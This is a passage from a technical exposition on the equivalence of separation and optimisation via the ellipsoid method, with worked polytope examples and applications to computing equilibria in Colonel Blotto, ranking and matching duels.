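- Some algorithm maximises any linear function over every polytope in the class, in time polynomial in n, log T and the length of the weight vector.

The theorem is about classes of polytopes because an algorithm for a single polytope could store all its inequalities, which makes that case trivial. A class might contain one polytope for every Blotto game, each specified by the game's short tables. T limits the corners directly, and it limits the inequalities indirectly because every facet has an inequality with integer coefficients smaller than (nT)ⁿ.

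Later versions of the theorem require only a bound on the facet complexity of P, not an interior point or full dimension. An algorithm with an optimisation oracle can find the missing information itself. It starts from any corner of P. In each round it chooses a nonzero vector c perpendicular to the directions and equation normals found so far, then maximises cᵀx and −cᵀx over P. If either answer has a different value of cᵀx from the first corner, it is a new corner in a new direction. Otherwise cᵀx is constant on P, which gives an equation that every point of P satisfies. After n rounds and about 2n oracle calls, the algorithm has all the equations, and the average of the corners it collected is an interior point of P within the subspace that the equations define.

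### The polar

The previous section covered the direction from separation to optimisation. For the reverse direction, shift P so that the interior point is the origin, and define the polar of P as

P* = {u : uᵀx ≤ 1 for every x in P}.

A point u of the polar represents an inequality that holds throughout P, scaled so that its right-hand side is 1. An inequality holds throughout P if it holds at the corners of P, so the polar has one inequality for each corner of P. The corners of the polar correspond to the facets of P. The cube and the cross-polytope from the first section are polars of each other, so their counts of corners and inequalities are swapped.

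Taking the polar twice gives P back. By definition, every x in P satisfies uᵀx ≤ 1 for all u in P*, so x is in the polar of P*. If y lies outside P, some c has cᵀy larger than γ, the maximum of cᵀx over P. Since the origin is an interior point, γ is positive, so c/γ is a point of P*. Its product with y exceeds 1, so y is not in the polar of P*.

Suppose now that an oracle can maximise any linear function over P. Separation over P takes three steps.

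1. *Separate over P\*.* Given u, ask the oracle for the point x of P at which uᵀx is largest. If the maximum is at most 1, then u lies in P*. If it is larger, then x itself is the separating vector, because every point w of P* satisfies xᵀw ≤ 1 and u does not.
2. *Optimise over P\*.* Run the ellipsoid method with the separation routine from step 1. If P contains a ball of radius r around the origin and lies in a ball of radius R, then P* contains a ball of radius 1/R and lies in one of radius 1/r, so the method has the two radii it needs.
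3. *Separate over P.* Given y, maximise yᵀu over P*. If the maximum is at most 1, then y lies in P, because P is the polar of P*. Otherwise the best u gives the inequality uᵀx ≤ 1, which holds on P and fails at y.

Step 3 is step 1 again with P and P* exchanged. The ellipsoid method runs only in step 2, but each separation query over P requires that full run. If an algorithm needs separation over P inside another ellipsoid run, as the maximin programme does, one run is nested in the other. If each run took the 1.2 million steps of the earlier Blotto illustration, the total would be about 1.4 × 10¹² calls to the best-response oracle.

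### A polygon and its polar

The region from the first section, with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, x₁ ≤ 3 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0, has (1, 1) as an interior point. Moving that point to the origin gives a polygon P with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1), (2, 0) and (−1, 3). Its inequalities, scaled to have 1 on the right, are

x₁/2 ≤ 1, x₁/2 + x₂/2 ≤ 1, −x₁ ≤ 1, −x₂ ≤ 1.

The polar therefore has corners (½, 0), (½, ½), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

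Suppose an algorithm has only an optimisation oracle for P, and wants to know whether y = (2, 1) belongs to P. It must maximise 2u₁ + u₂ over the polar. Three queries are enough if they are well chosen (the ellipsoid method would need more, since it always queries the centre):

| Query u | Best corner of P | Value of uᵀx | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (2, 0) | 2 | cut 2u₁ ≤ 1 |
| (0.5, 0.8) | (−1, 3) | 1.9 | cut −u₁ + 3u₂ ≤ 1 |
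| (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0), tied with (−1, 3) | 1 | u lies in P* |

At (½, ½) the objective is 1.5. Adding 7/6 of the first cut to 1/3 of the second gives 2u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1.5, so 1.5 is the maximum. Because 1.5 exceeds 1, y lies outside P, and the inequality x₁/2 + x₂/2 ≤ 1 separates y from P. In the original coordinates this is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, which the algorithm has found without access to the list of inequalities.

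The multipliers express y through the two corners that the oracle returned, as 7/6 · (2, 0) + 1/3 · (−1, 3), with weights that add up to 1.5. By duality, 1.5 is the smallest total weight of any nonnegative combination of corners that equals y. For a point of P, the smallest total is at most 1, and any remaining weight goes to the origin, which is itself a mixture of corners.

### Approximate forms

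Because the exact optimum over a curved set may be irrational, as it is for x₁ + x₂ over the unit disc, Grötschel and colleagues call the exact problems strong and define weak versions with an error ε:

- Weak optimisation: given c and ε, find a rational point y within distance ε of K such that cᵀx ≤ cᵀy + ε for every x in K.
- Weak separation: given y and ε, either conclude that y is within distance ε of K, or find a vector c of length at least 1 such that cᵀx ≤ cᵀy + ε for every x in K.

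Without the condition on the length of c, a vector close to zero would satisfy the inequality for any y. The equivalence theorem holds for the weak problems on any class of convex sets whose input includes an interior point, the radius r of a ball around that point inside K, and the radius R of a ball that contains K. The running time may grow only polynomially in log(1/ε). De Oliveira Filho (2014) points out in *The Ellipsoid Method* that this bound makes it possible to round to exact answers, and that for rational polytopes such rounding turns the weak theorem into the strong one.

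The outer radius is a mild assumption. Grötschel and colleagues proved that the inner ball is necessary for general convex sets, even with an exact separation oracle. Take a thin sausage around a segment of length 1 that starts at the origin, at an unknown angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Whenever an algorithm queries a point inside the sausage, an adversary can replace the sausage with a thinner one inside it that misses the point. After any number of queries, the answers are consistent with both a sausage around a segment of length 1 and one around a segment of length ½ in the same direction. The maxima of x₁ + x₂ over the two sausages differ by at least ½, so the algorithm can't determine which is correct. A known inner radius limits how thin the sausage can become. For rational polytopes, T provides that limit.

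The weak theorem also covers semidefinite programmes. If a symmetric matrix Y has a negative eigenvalue, some vector a satisfies aᵀYa < 0, and the inequality aᵀXa ≥ 0 separates Y from the positive semidefinite matrices. De Oliveira Filho contrasts these with copositive matrices, which must satisfy aᵀXa ≥ 0 only for vectors a without negative entries. Separation from the copositive matrices is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm optimises over them unless P = NP.

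### When membership is enough

A separation oracle is also a membership oracle, since it reports whether a point lies in the set. Whether a membership oracle can be turned into a separation oracle depends on what else the algorithm knows. Suppose K is an interval of length 2 somewhere between −R and R. Fewer than R − 1 queries always leave an unqueried gap longer than 2, so the answer to all of them may be "no". If R is a billion, almost a billion membership queries can fail to find K. A separation oracle would also indicate on which side of the query point K lies, so about thirty queries would find it.

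If an interior point of K is known, a membership oracle is enough for separation. With that point as the origin, let g(y) be the number by which y must be divided to reach the boundary of K. Binary search along the ray through y computes g(y) from membership answers. The function g is convex, at most 1 on K and greater than 1 outside, so a subgradient of g at a point outside K gives a separating vector.

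In the polygon above, the ray from the origin through y = (2, 1) leaves P at (4/3, 2/3), so g(y) = 1.5. At the nearby points (2.1, 1) and (2, 1.1), the same search gives 1.55. The slope is 0.05/0.1 = ½ in each direction, so the inequality is again x₁/2 + x₂/2 ≤ 1. This shortcut fails where g has a kink, because the slope is undefined there. In 1976, Yudin and Nemirovski used a variant of the ellipsoid method, whose cuts need not pass through the centre, to prove that the reduction works in every case.

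Strategy polytopes are usually flat, and a membership oracle on its own is useless for a flat polytope because it answers "no" for almost every point. The algorithm also needs the equations that the polytope satisfies and a point in its interior relative to them. An optimisation oracle can find both, as described above, but then the algorithm no longer needs the membership oracle.

### Writing a point as a mixture of corners

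Solving the maximin programme for Blotto gives a marginal vector, but a colonel has to send whole troops to battlefields. To play the strategy, the colonel needs a probability distribution over actual divisions, which means writing the vector as a weighted average of corners. A theorem of Constantin Carathéodory guarantees that n + 1 corners always suffice in n dimensions. Grötschel and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds them, for any class of rational polytopes with a separation or optimisation algorithm:

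1. Start with y₀ = y and any corner x₀ of P.
2. Follow the ray from x₀ through y₀ to the last point of P on it, and call that point y₁. Then y₀ is a weighted average of x₀ and y₁.
3. Query the separation oracle slightly beyond y₁ to get a facet that contains y₁.
4. Find a corner x₁ on that facet, and repeat from y₁ with x₁ in place of x₀.

Each round adds a facet, and all later points lie on every facet found so far. The face where these facets meet loses at least one dimension each round, so after at most n rounds it is a single corner. To find a corner on several facets, the algorithm maximises the sum of their left-hand sides. This sum reaches its upper limit only where all the inequalities hold with equality.

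Take the unit square and the point y = (0.6, 0.3). Starting from the corner (0, 0), the ray through y leaves the square at y₁ = (1, 0.5), on the edge x₁ = 1, and y = 0.4 · (0, 0) + 0.6 · y₁. Choose (1, 0) as the next corner. The ray from it through y₁ ends at (1, 1), which is a corner, and y₁ is halfway between the two. Therefore

y = 0.4 · (0, 0) + 0.3 · (1, 0) + 0.3 · (1, 1).

Suppose a defender wants to guard one target with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3. The defender can guard neither with probability 0.4, only the first with probability 0.3 and both with probability 0.3. This uses three pure strategies, whereas guarding each target independently with the same probabilities would use four. In the Blotto game with 20 troops and 10 battlefields, the strategy polytope has at most 199 dimensions, so some optimal mixed strategy uses at most 200 of the 10,015,005 ways to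 divide the troops.

The same algorithm, applied to the polar, finds optimal dual solutions even when the dual has exponentially many variables and the ellipsoid method cannot run on it directly. Let γ be the maximum of cᵀx over P. Then c/γ lies on the boundary of the polar, and writing it as a convex combination of the polar's vertices gives c as a nonnegative combination of the facet normals of P.

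For the polygon and the objective 3x₁ + 2x₂, the maximum in the shifted coordinates is 6, at (2, 0). The point (3, 2)/6 = (½, ⅓) equals 2/3 · (½, ½) + 1/3 · (½, 0). Multiplying the weights 2/3 and 1/3 by 6 and undoing the scaling of the inequalities gives the multipliers 2 for x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 and 1 for x₁ ≤ 3, which are the dual solution from the first section.

### Intersections and hard problems

To separate a point from the intersection of two polytopes, it is enough to check the point against each in turn. Optimising over the intersection is usually less obvious, but by the theorem it is enough to be able to optimise over each polytope separately, provided the usual interior point exists. Suppose a firm wants to pair workers with jobs, and each pair has a value. If the only rule is that each worker takes at most one job, the firm picks the best job for each worker. If the only rule is that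 each job goes to at most one worker, it picks the best worker for each job. The theorem combines these two methods into an algorithm that maximises over vectors satisfying both rules.

In this example the corners of the intersection have whole-number coordinates, so the answer is an actual assignment. This holds for any two such rules, and more generally for any two of the structures called matroids. With a third rule, such as every pair also needing one of a limited number of machines, the theorem still gives an algorithm for the intersection of the three polytopes. But that intersection may have fractional corners, and finding the best whole-number assignment is NP-hard.

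Because the equivalence runs both ways, it can also prove hardness, and Grötschel and colleagues used it to show that computing the weighted fractional chromatic number is NP-hard. In this problem, each vertex of a graph needs a given amount of service time, only vertices with no edges between them can be served at once, and the aim is to minimise the total time. The dual has one constraint for every set of vertices with no edges between them, and separation for the dual means finding the heaviest such set, which is known to be NP-hard.

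### Perfect matchings

A perfect matching in a graph is a set of edges that touches every vertex exactly once. The complete graph on 20 vertices has 190 edges and 654,729,075 perfect matchings. Each matching corresponds to a vector with a 1 for every edge it uses and a 0 for every other edge. Let P be the convex hull of these vectors. Maximising a linear function over P then means finding a perfect matching of greatest total weight, where the weight of each edge is its coefficient in the function.

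Jack Edmonds proved in 1965 that P consists of all vectors x that satisfy three conditions:

- x(e) ≥ 0 for every edge e.
- At every vertex, the values of the edges that meet there add up to 1.
- For every set S with an odd number of vertices, the values of the edges with exactly one end in S add up to at least 1.

The last condition holds for every perfect matching because the vertices of an odd set cannot all be paired with each other, so at least one edge must leave the set. The other two conditions are not enough. For example, if six vertices form two triangles and each triangle edge has value ½, the values at every vertex sum to 1, but no edge with a positive value leaves either triangle, so the last condition fails. A set and its complement impose the same condition, so 20 vertices give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 odd-set conditions, and 100 vertices give about 3 × 10²⁹.

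A separation oracle can check the first two conditions directly. For the odd-set conditions, it treats the values x(e) as capacities and finds an odd cut (the edges leaving an odd set) of smallest total capacity. If this capacity is at least 1, all the odd-set conditions hold, and otherwise the cut gives a violated inequality. Manfred Padberg and M. R. Rao showed in 1979 how to find such a cut with ordinary minimum-cut computations.

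One way to find the smallest odd cut uses a tree that Ralph Gomory and Te Chiang Hu introduced in 1961. The tree connects all n vertices, and removing any tree edge uv splits the vertices into two groups that form a minimum cut between u and v. Building it takes n − 1 minimum-cut computations. The smallest odd cut is the smallest of the cuts given by tree edges whose removal leaves two groups of odd size.

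Let S be an odd set with the smallest cut. Removing every tree edge with exactly one end in S breaks the tree into pieces, each entirely inside or entirely outside S. If each of those edges split the vertices into even groups, every piece would have even size, and so would S. At least one of the edges, uv, therefore splits the vertices into odd groups. That split is a minimum cut between u and v, and the cut around S also separates u from v, so the split is no larger than the cut around S and is also a smallest odd cut. For 20 vertices, this method replaces 262,144 checks with 19 minimum-cut computations.

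With this oracle, the ellipsoid method finds a perfect matching of greatest weight in polynomial time. Edmonds had already given a direct algorithm in 1965, which improves a matching step by step and shrinks certain odd cycles, called blossoms, into single vertices. His algorithm is far faster, but the theorem shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for either separation or optimisation gives one for the other. The polar construction therefore turns Edmonds's algorithm into a separation oracle without requiring the odd-cut inequalities.

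Claw-free graphs, in which no vertex has three mutually unconnected neighbours, provided a real case of this kind in 1981. George Minty had found a polynomial algorithm for the heaviest set of mutually unconnected vertices in these graphs, but nobody had a full list of the inequalities for the corresponding polytope. The theorem still gives a polynomial-time separation algorithm for it. Much the same is true in a game when a player has an efficient best-response algorithm but nobody has described the strategy polytope.

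### Polytopes with no short description

Adding variables sometimes shortens a polytope's list of inequalities. The cross-polytope in fifty dimensions has about 10¹⁵ inequalities, but adding fifty variables t₁, …, t₅₀ with −tᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ tᵢ and t₁ + … + t₅₀ ≤ 1 describes it with 101. The new polytope has a hundred dimensions, and dropping the t coordinates projects it onto the original. The smallest number of inequalities in any such description of a polytope P is called the extension complexity of P.

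*Markovian protocols and an upper bound on the extension complexity* (Szusterman, 2026) includes another example, the permutahedron, which is the convex hull of all orderings of the numbers 1 to n. The permutahedron has 2ⁿ − 2 facets, but a formulation with an n × n table of probabilities, in which entry (i, j) is the chance that item i gets number j, needs only n² inequalities. If every polynomial-time optimisation problem had a formulation of polynomial size, separation oracles would be convenient but not necessary, since an ordinary solver could handle the smaller formulation.

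Perfect matchings are a counterexample. Mihalis Yannakakis had shown around 1990 how to measure the extension complexity of a polytope P, the smallest number of inequalities in any polytope that projects onto P. He used the slack matrix, which has a row for every inequality of P and a column for every corner. Each entry is the slack, the amount by which the corner satisfies the inequality. Suppose a polytope Q with r inequalities projects onto P. Each corner of P comes from a point of Q, which has r slacks, one for each inequality of Q. Each inequality of P is a non-negative combination of the inequalities of Q. Multiplying each slack by its multiplier and adding up gives the entry of the slack matrix, so the matrix is a product of two non-negative matrices with inner dimension r. Yannakakis also proved the converse, so the extension complexity is exactly the smallest r for which such a factorisation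 exists.

For an odd set S and a perfect matching with k edges leaving S, the entry is k − 1. Thomas Rothvoss proved in 2014 that no factorisation of polynomial size produces these entries, and that every linear formulation of the perfect matching polytope needs at least 2^(cn) inequalities for some constant c > 0. A natural attempt at a short factorisation, which fails from k = 5 onwards, uses one term for each of the roughly n⁴/8 pairs of edges, equal to 1 if both edges leave S and both belong to the matching. The terms add up to k(k − 1)/2. Multiplying by 2/3 gives the correct values for k = 1 and k = 3, but for k = 5 it gives 6.7 instead of 4, and the error grows with k.

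The best upper bounds are also exponential, though smaller than Edmonds's list. Szusterman gives a bound of ln(n) · n³ · 1.5ⁿ inequalities for matchings that may leave some vertices unpaired. This is the first bound below 2ⁿ for that polytope. For 100 vertices it is about 2 × 10²⁴, compared with about 6 × 10²⁹ in Edmonds's description.

The formulation is so long because it is exact. For matchings that may leave vertices unpaired, the odd-set condition limits the total value inside an odd set S to (|S| − 1)/2, which for large sets is only slightly stricter than the limit of |S|/2 already given by the vertex conditions. If a formulation includes only the conditions for odd sets with fewer than k vertices, multiplying any of its solutions by 1 − 1/k makes it satisfy the omitted conditions too. The formulation therefore overestimates the maximum by a factor of at most k/(k − 1), and for a fixed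 k its length is polynomial in n, although a large power of n.

Plain bipartite matching, where every edge joins a vertex in one of two groups to a vertex in the other, has a formulation of size n², the same table of probabilities as for the permutahedron. Now suppose some edges are red and only perfect matchings with an odd number of red edges are allowed. *The Exact Bipartite Matching Polytope Has Exponential Extension Complexity* (2022) proves that the resulting polytope has no short linear formulation, even though a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm finds its best corner for any weights.

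Semidefinite constraints are more expressive than linear ones, so researchers asked whether a small semidefinite programme could describe perfect matchings. In *The matching problem has no small symmetric SDP* (2015), Braun, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that no small symmetric programme can. A programme is symmetric if relabelling the vertices of the graph only rearranges it. They showed that a small symmetric programme would yield a short algebraic proof that a graph with an odd number of vertices has no perfect matching, and Dima Grigoriev had shown in 2001 that no such short proof exists.

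The symmetry condition was a serious restriction. Braun and colleagues note that for matchings with only about log n edges, asymmetric linear formulations can have polynomial size but symmetric ones cannot. The general question stayed open until 6 October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of proofs by an internal model. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the model proved that the semidefinite complexity of perfect matching is exponential.

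If a player's pure strategies are the perfect matchings of a graph, any linear or semidefinite programme that describes the strategy polytope exactly is too long to write down when the graph is large. The ellipsoid method can still optimise over the polytope in polynomial time. For a graph with a few dozen vertices, each step computes a few dozen minimum cuts.

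## Best responses as separation oracles in zero-sum games, 1994 to 2016

Many strategy polytopes can be described by a short list of inequalities, in which case an ordinary linear programme finds an equilibrium without an oracle. Game theorists took this approach first, and it worked as long as someone could find the list. Games whose pure strategies are perfect matchings are unusually awkward to solve this way.

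### Game trees

Game theorists draw a game with several moves, such as a card game, as a tree. A pure strategy fixes a move for every situation the player might face, so the number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree. Suppose a player receives one of 13 cards and either bets or checks. If the player checks and the opponent bets, the player then folds or calls. Each card allows three plans (bet, check then fold, check then call), so the player has 3¹³ = 1,594,323 pure strategies.

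Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel showed in 1994 how to solve zero-sum games of this kind with a linear programme about as large as the tree. Their variables are the probabilities of sequences of the player's own moves. In the card game, each card has four variables, x(bet), x(check), x(check, fold) and x(check, call), which must be non-negative and satisfy

x(bet) + x(check) = 1

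x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check).

So 52 variables and 26 equations describe the strategy polytope. The probability of reaching a given end of the tree is the product of the probability of the deal, one of the player's variables and one of the opponent's. The expected payoff is therefore xᵀMy, where M has a non-zero entry only for pairs of sequences that can together lead to an end of the tree.

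Turning a solution back into a strategy takes one division. After checking with a given card, the player calls with probability x(check, call)/x(check). The method requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Without it, two different histories of a player's own moves could lead to the same decision, and the equation for that decision would have no single variable for its right-hand side.

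### Duels between algorithms

In *Dueling Algorithms*, Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues (2011) applied the same idea to games that seem to have little to do with trees, in which two players compete for the better solution to a classic optimisation problem. In the ranking duel, two search engines each rank n pages. A user wants page i with known probability p(i) and picks the engine that ranks it higher. A tie counts as half a win for each.

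A search engine with no rival minimises the user's expected search by listing pages from most to least likely, but this greedy order can lose badly to a competitor. If all pages are almost equally likely, a rival can move the greedy engine's top page to the bottom and every other page up one place. With a hundred pages, the rival then wins about 99 per cent of the time. Other textbook algorithms are less vulnerable. The best reply to standard binary search wins at most 5/8 of the time, and for Huffman coding, the standard way to compress symbols of known frequency, the worst case lies between 2/3 and 3/4.

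With three equally likely pages, the duel resembles rock, paper, scissors. The order ABC loses to BCA, which loses to CAB, which loses to ABC. Choosing one of the three at random puts each page in each position with probability 1/3, and every opposing order then wins half the time.

In general, let x(i, j) be the probability that page i stands in position j. These probabilities add up to 1 for each page and for each position, and by a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann every non-negative table with these sums comes from some mixture of rankings. The expected payoff of x against a rival's table y is

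Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ x(i, j) · (½ y(i, j) + Σₖ﹥ⱼ y(i, k)),

which is bilinear. With 20 pages there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, but the strategy polytope needs only 400 variables and 40 equations.

A short description of the opponent's polytope also removes the long list of payoff constraints. Suppose the polytope consists of the points y with wᵢᵀy ≥ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m. Against a fixed x, the opponent minimises xᵀMy over these points. By strong duality, the minimum equals the largest value of Σ λᵢbᵢ over non-negative multipliers λᵢ with Σ λᵢwᵢ = xᵀM. Immorlica and colleagues substitute this for the payoff constraints, so that the game becomes

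maximise Σ λᵢbᵢ subject to x ∈ K, λ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢwᵢ = xᵀM,

where K is the player's own strategy polytope. The programme has one multiplier for each inequality of the opponent's polytope, instead of one constraint for each opposing strategy. For a plain matrix game it reduces to the maximin programme. The opponent's probabilities satisfy yⱼ ≥ 0 and add up to 1, and if U is the multiplier of that equation, the last condition becomes (xᵀM)ⱼ = λⱼ + U, or (xᵀM)ⱼ ≥ U.

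Immorlica and colleagues write that the method needs an efficient map from strategies to points, a payoff matrix M, polynomially many constraints that define K, and a rounding algorithm that turns any point of K into a random strategy. The map and the matrix are often easy to find, but the constraints and the rounding algorithm can be much harder, and each game needs its own. In the compression duel, for example, a strategy is a binary tree, represented by the depths of its nodes. Immorlica and colleagues did not know how to test efficiently whether a list of depths comes from a mixture of trees, so they solved the game only approximately.

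### One best response for each player

Ahmadinejad and colleagues, whose marginal vectors for Colonel Blotto appeared in the first section, removed the need for both the list of constraints and the special rounding algorithm. All they require is a routine that finds the best pure strategy for any table of weights. Their programme for player A is

maximise U subject to x ∈ S and xᵀMy ≥ U for every pure strategy y of player B,

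where S is A's strategy polytope. Both x ∈ S, the membership constraint, and the payoff constraints may stand for exponentially many inequalities. The ellipsoid method keeps a current x and a current U, and at each step it needs either a violated inequality or a confirmation that there is none. Two best-response routines provide this, B's for the payoff constraints and A's for membership.

One call to B's best-response routine checks all the payoff constraints. With x fixed, xᵀMy is a linear function of y, with the entries of xᵀM as weights, and B's best response y* is the pure strategy that minimises it. If xᵀMy* is at least U, every payoff constraint holds. Otherwise, the constraint for y* fails by the largest margin. This works even if the current x lies outside S and so isn't a strategy, provided that the routine accepts arbitrary weights.

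Testing membership in S is less direct, because A's best-response routine is a linear optimisation oracle for S, not a separation oracle. The 1981 theorem builds a separation oracle from it with a second, inner ellipsoid run. This inner run searches for weights that give x a higher score than every pure strategy of A, and at each step it calls A's routine to check whether the proposed weights do so.

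Take the first section's impostor, which has two troops and sends one to battlefield 1 for certain and either none or two to battlefield 2, with probability ½ each. Give weight 1 to "one troop on battlefield 1", to "no troops on battlefield 2" and to "two troops on battlefield 2", and weight 0 to everything else. The impostor scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. The real plans are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and each scores exactly 1. A single call to A's routine confirms that 1 is the maximum, so the inequality

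x(1, 1) + x(2, 0) + x(2, 2) ≤ 1,

where x(i, t) is the probability that battlefield i gets t troops, holds for every mixed strategy and rules out the impostor. The same weights show why the programme needs the membership constraint. In a game with these weights as payoffs, a programme without it would report a value of 2, although no plan earns more than 1.

The ellipsoid method can use a violated inequality of either kind. Testing the payoff constraints first takes less computation, because that test needs one best response, while the membership test needs a whole inner run. B's strategy polytope needs no membership test, because B's routine returns only valid pure strategies. One can find B's equilibrium strategy by solving the same programme with the players' roles swapped, or by taking the dual multipliers on the payoff constraints, which are the probabilities of an optimal mixture for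 B.

### From marginals back to pure strategies

The facet-by-facet decomposition from the previous section would turn the solution x into probabilities for A's pure strategies. Ahmadinejad and colleagues also describe a method that reuses the ellipsoid run.

A mixed strategy that yields x consists of probabilities α(z), one for each pure strategy z, that add up to 1 and satisfy Σ α(z)z = x. Finding them means solving a linear programme with an enormous number of variables but only one more equation than x has entries. Its dual has few variables and one constraint for each pure strategy, and A's best-response routine finds a violated constraint whenever there is one. The ellipsoid method can therefore solve the dual, collecting a polynomial number of violated constraints, each corresponding to a pure strategy.

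The method used only the collected constraints to prove that the dual has no better solution, so deleting all the others leaves the optimum unchanged. By duality, the original programme has an optimal solution that uses only the collected pure strategies. The programme restricted to those strategies is small enough to write out, and any standard solver returns the probabilities.

The computation therefore needs access to A's strategies only through a way to optimise over them. Ahmadinejad and colleagues believed they were the first to state the general reduction, although they noted that Haifeng Xu and colleagues had implicitly used a similar idea in 2014 for a class of security games.

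### Polynomially separable games

Ahmadinejad and colleagues call a zero-sum game polynomially separable if it meets two conditions:

1. Each pure strategy of either player corresponds to a point in a space of polynomially many dimensions, and the payoff is xᵀMy for a matrix M.
2. For any weights α and any number α₀, a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether some pure strategy x satisfies α₀ + αᵀx ≥ 0.

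They prove that a polynomial-time algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of every such game.

Because the payoff is bilinear, each opposing pure strategy gives a linear constraint on x, and each player finds a best response by maximising a linear function. The dimension has to be small because the ellipsoid method takes more steps as the number of variables grows. Any finite game is bilinear if x lists the probabilities of all pure strategies, but for Blotto that list has millions of entries or far more.

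In games such as Blotto, where every coordinate of a pure strategy is 0 or 1, the yes-or-no query in the second condition is equivalent to a best-response routine. Binary search on α₀ gives the largest value of αᵀx. To find a strategy that attains it, an algorithm can go through the coordinates in turn, lower each weight by a large amount and test whether the maximum falls. If it does not, some best strategy has a 0 in that coordinate, and the algorithm keeps the lower weight. Otherwise it restores the original weight. At the end, setting the coordinates with their original weights to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a best strategy. The reduction uses the query for the payoff constraints, the membership constraint and the decomposition.

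Any game that Immorlica and colleagues could solve with a short list of inequalities also satisfies the second condition, because adding one inequality to a short list still gives an ordinary linear programme. The converse is false, as the matching duel below shows.

### Best responses in Colonel Blotto

A colonel with m troops and k battlefields faces a table of weights c(i, t), the value of sending t troops to battlefield i. When the table describes a best response, each weight is an average over the opponent's marginals y(i, s):

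c(i, t) = Σₛ y(i, s) · u(i, t, s),

where u(i, t, s) is the payoff on battlefield i when t troops meet s. Suppose that a battlefield is worth 3, that ties win nothing, and that the opponent sends no troops there with probability 2/3 and one troop with probability 1/3. Then sending 0, 1, 2 or 3 troops is worth 0, 2, 3 or 3.

The best plan comes from a dynamic programme, a method that solves a series of smaller problems and reuses their answers. Let d(i, t) be the largest total from the first i battlefields with exactly t troops. If the last of these battlefields gets j troops, the others share t − j, so

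d(i, t) = max over j from 0 to t of d(i − 1, t − j) + c(i, j).

Take three troops, three battlefields and these weights:

| Troops sent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Battlefield 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Battlefield 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

With battlefield 1 alone, the totals are the first row. Adding battlefield 2 gives

| Troops used on battlefields 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
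|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best total | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Troops on battlefield 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

For three troops, the four candidates are 3 + 0, 3 + 1, 2 + 4 and 0 + 4, and the best is 2 + 4 = 6. On battlefield 3, sending 0, 1, 2 or 3 troops gives 6 + 0, 4 + 1, 2 + 2 or 0 + 5, so it is best to send none. Working backwards, we assign no troops to battlefield 3, two to battlefield 2 and the remaining one to battlefield 1. The best response is therefore (1, 2, 0), worth 6. Sending all three troops to battlefield 3, which has the largest single entry in the table, gives only 5.

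Checking all ten plans would be quicker for a game this small. With 20 troops and 10 battlefields, the dynamic programme compares 1,890 candidate values instead of 10,015,005 plans. With 100 troops and 20 battlefields, it compares 92,920 values instead of about 4.9 × 10²¹ plans.

The recursion has to start from d(0, 0) = 0 and treat d(0, t) as impossible for every t above zero. Ahmadinejad and colleagues set every d(0, t) to 0, which allows troops to go unassigned. This makes no difference when extra troops never lower the total, but the weights in a membership test can be negative. Suppose one troop must go to one of two battlefields, and sending it to either one adds −1 to the total. The best total is −1, but their recursion returns 0 and a plan that sends the troop nowhere.

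The reduction needs only this routine, which finds a violated payoff constraint when the weights are built from the opponent's marginals and tests membership when they arise in the inner ellipsoid run. The reduction allows any payoff table on each battlefield, and the colonels may have different numbers of troops.

### Blotto without the ellipsoid method

Two nested runs of the ellipsoid method solve the problem in polynomial time, but they are impractical. In 2016 Behnezhad and colleagues, who had pointed out that some candidate marginals do not correspond to any mixed strategy, replaced the ellipsoid runs with a linear programme derived directly from the dynamic programme.

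The colonel's choices can be drawn as a graph with a node for every pair of a battlefield and a number of troops still unassigned, and an arrow for every number of troops that the colonel might send next. A plan is a path from "all troops left" to "none left". A mixed strategy is a flow of one unit from start to finish, where the amount on each arrow is the probability that the colonel's path uses it, and the flow into every intermediate node equals the flow out. The marginal x(i, t) is the total flow on the arrows that send t troops to battlefield i. For 20 troops and 10 battlefields, the graph has 1,890 arrows, one for each candidate value that the dynamic programme compares.

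The flow equations describe the strategy polytope exactly with a modest number of extra variables, so the linear programme of Immorlica and colleagues applies after all. An ordinary solver finds the equilibrium, and a player samples a plan from it by following the graph's arrows at random, choosing each with probability proportional to its flow. The same method gives short descriptions for many other best-response problems that a dynamic programme solves by finding a best path through a small acyclic graph.

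Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2025), in *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games*, extended the flow programme to games with a second stage. After the troops arrive, the two sides play a zero-sum game on each battlefield, with payoffs that depend on how many troops each side sent there. When the total payoff is the sum over battlefields, it is still bilinear, and the linear programme remains polynomial in size.

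### Rankings and matchings

In the ranking duel, a best response assigns each page to one position to maximise the total weight. This is the assignment problem, for which fast algorithms have existed for decades. In the binary search duel, two players build search trees over the same keys, and a dynamic programme finds a best response. For each range of keys and each depth, it tries every key in the range as the root and adds the best trees for the keys on either side, one level deeper. Ahmadinejad and colleagues thus recover Immorlica and colleagues' results for both duels without an explicit list of inequalities.

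Their new example is the matching duel. Two websites each pair up the same group of people, and a weight on every pair measures how well it suits the two people in it. A person drawn at random, with known probabilities, chooses the website that offers the pair with the greater weight. The pure strategies are perfect matchings. If x(e) is the probability that a website's matching includes the pair e, the payoff is

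Σ over persons v of p(v) · Σ over pairs e, f containing v of x(e) · y(f) · sign(w(e) − w(f)).

Against fixed probabilities y, the weight of each pair e is the sum of contributions from the two people in it, and the best response is a maximum-weight perfect matching, which Edmonds's algorithm finds. The ranking duel is the special case in which the graph is bipartite, with pages on one side and positions on the other.

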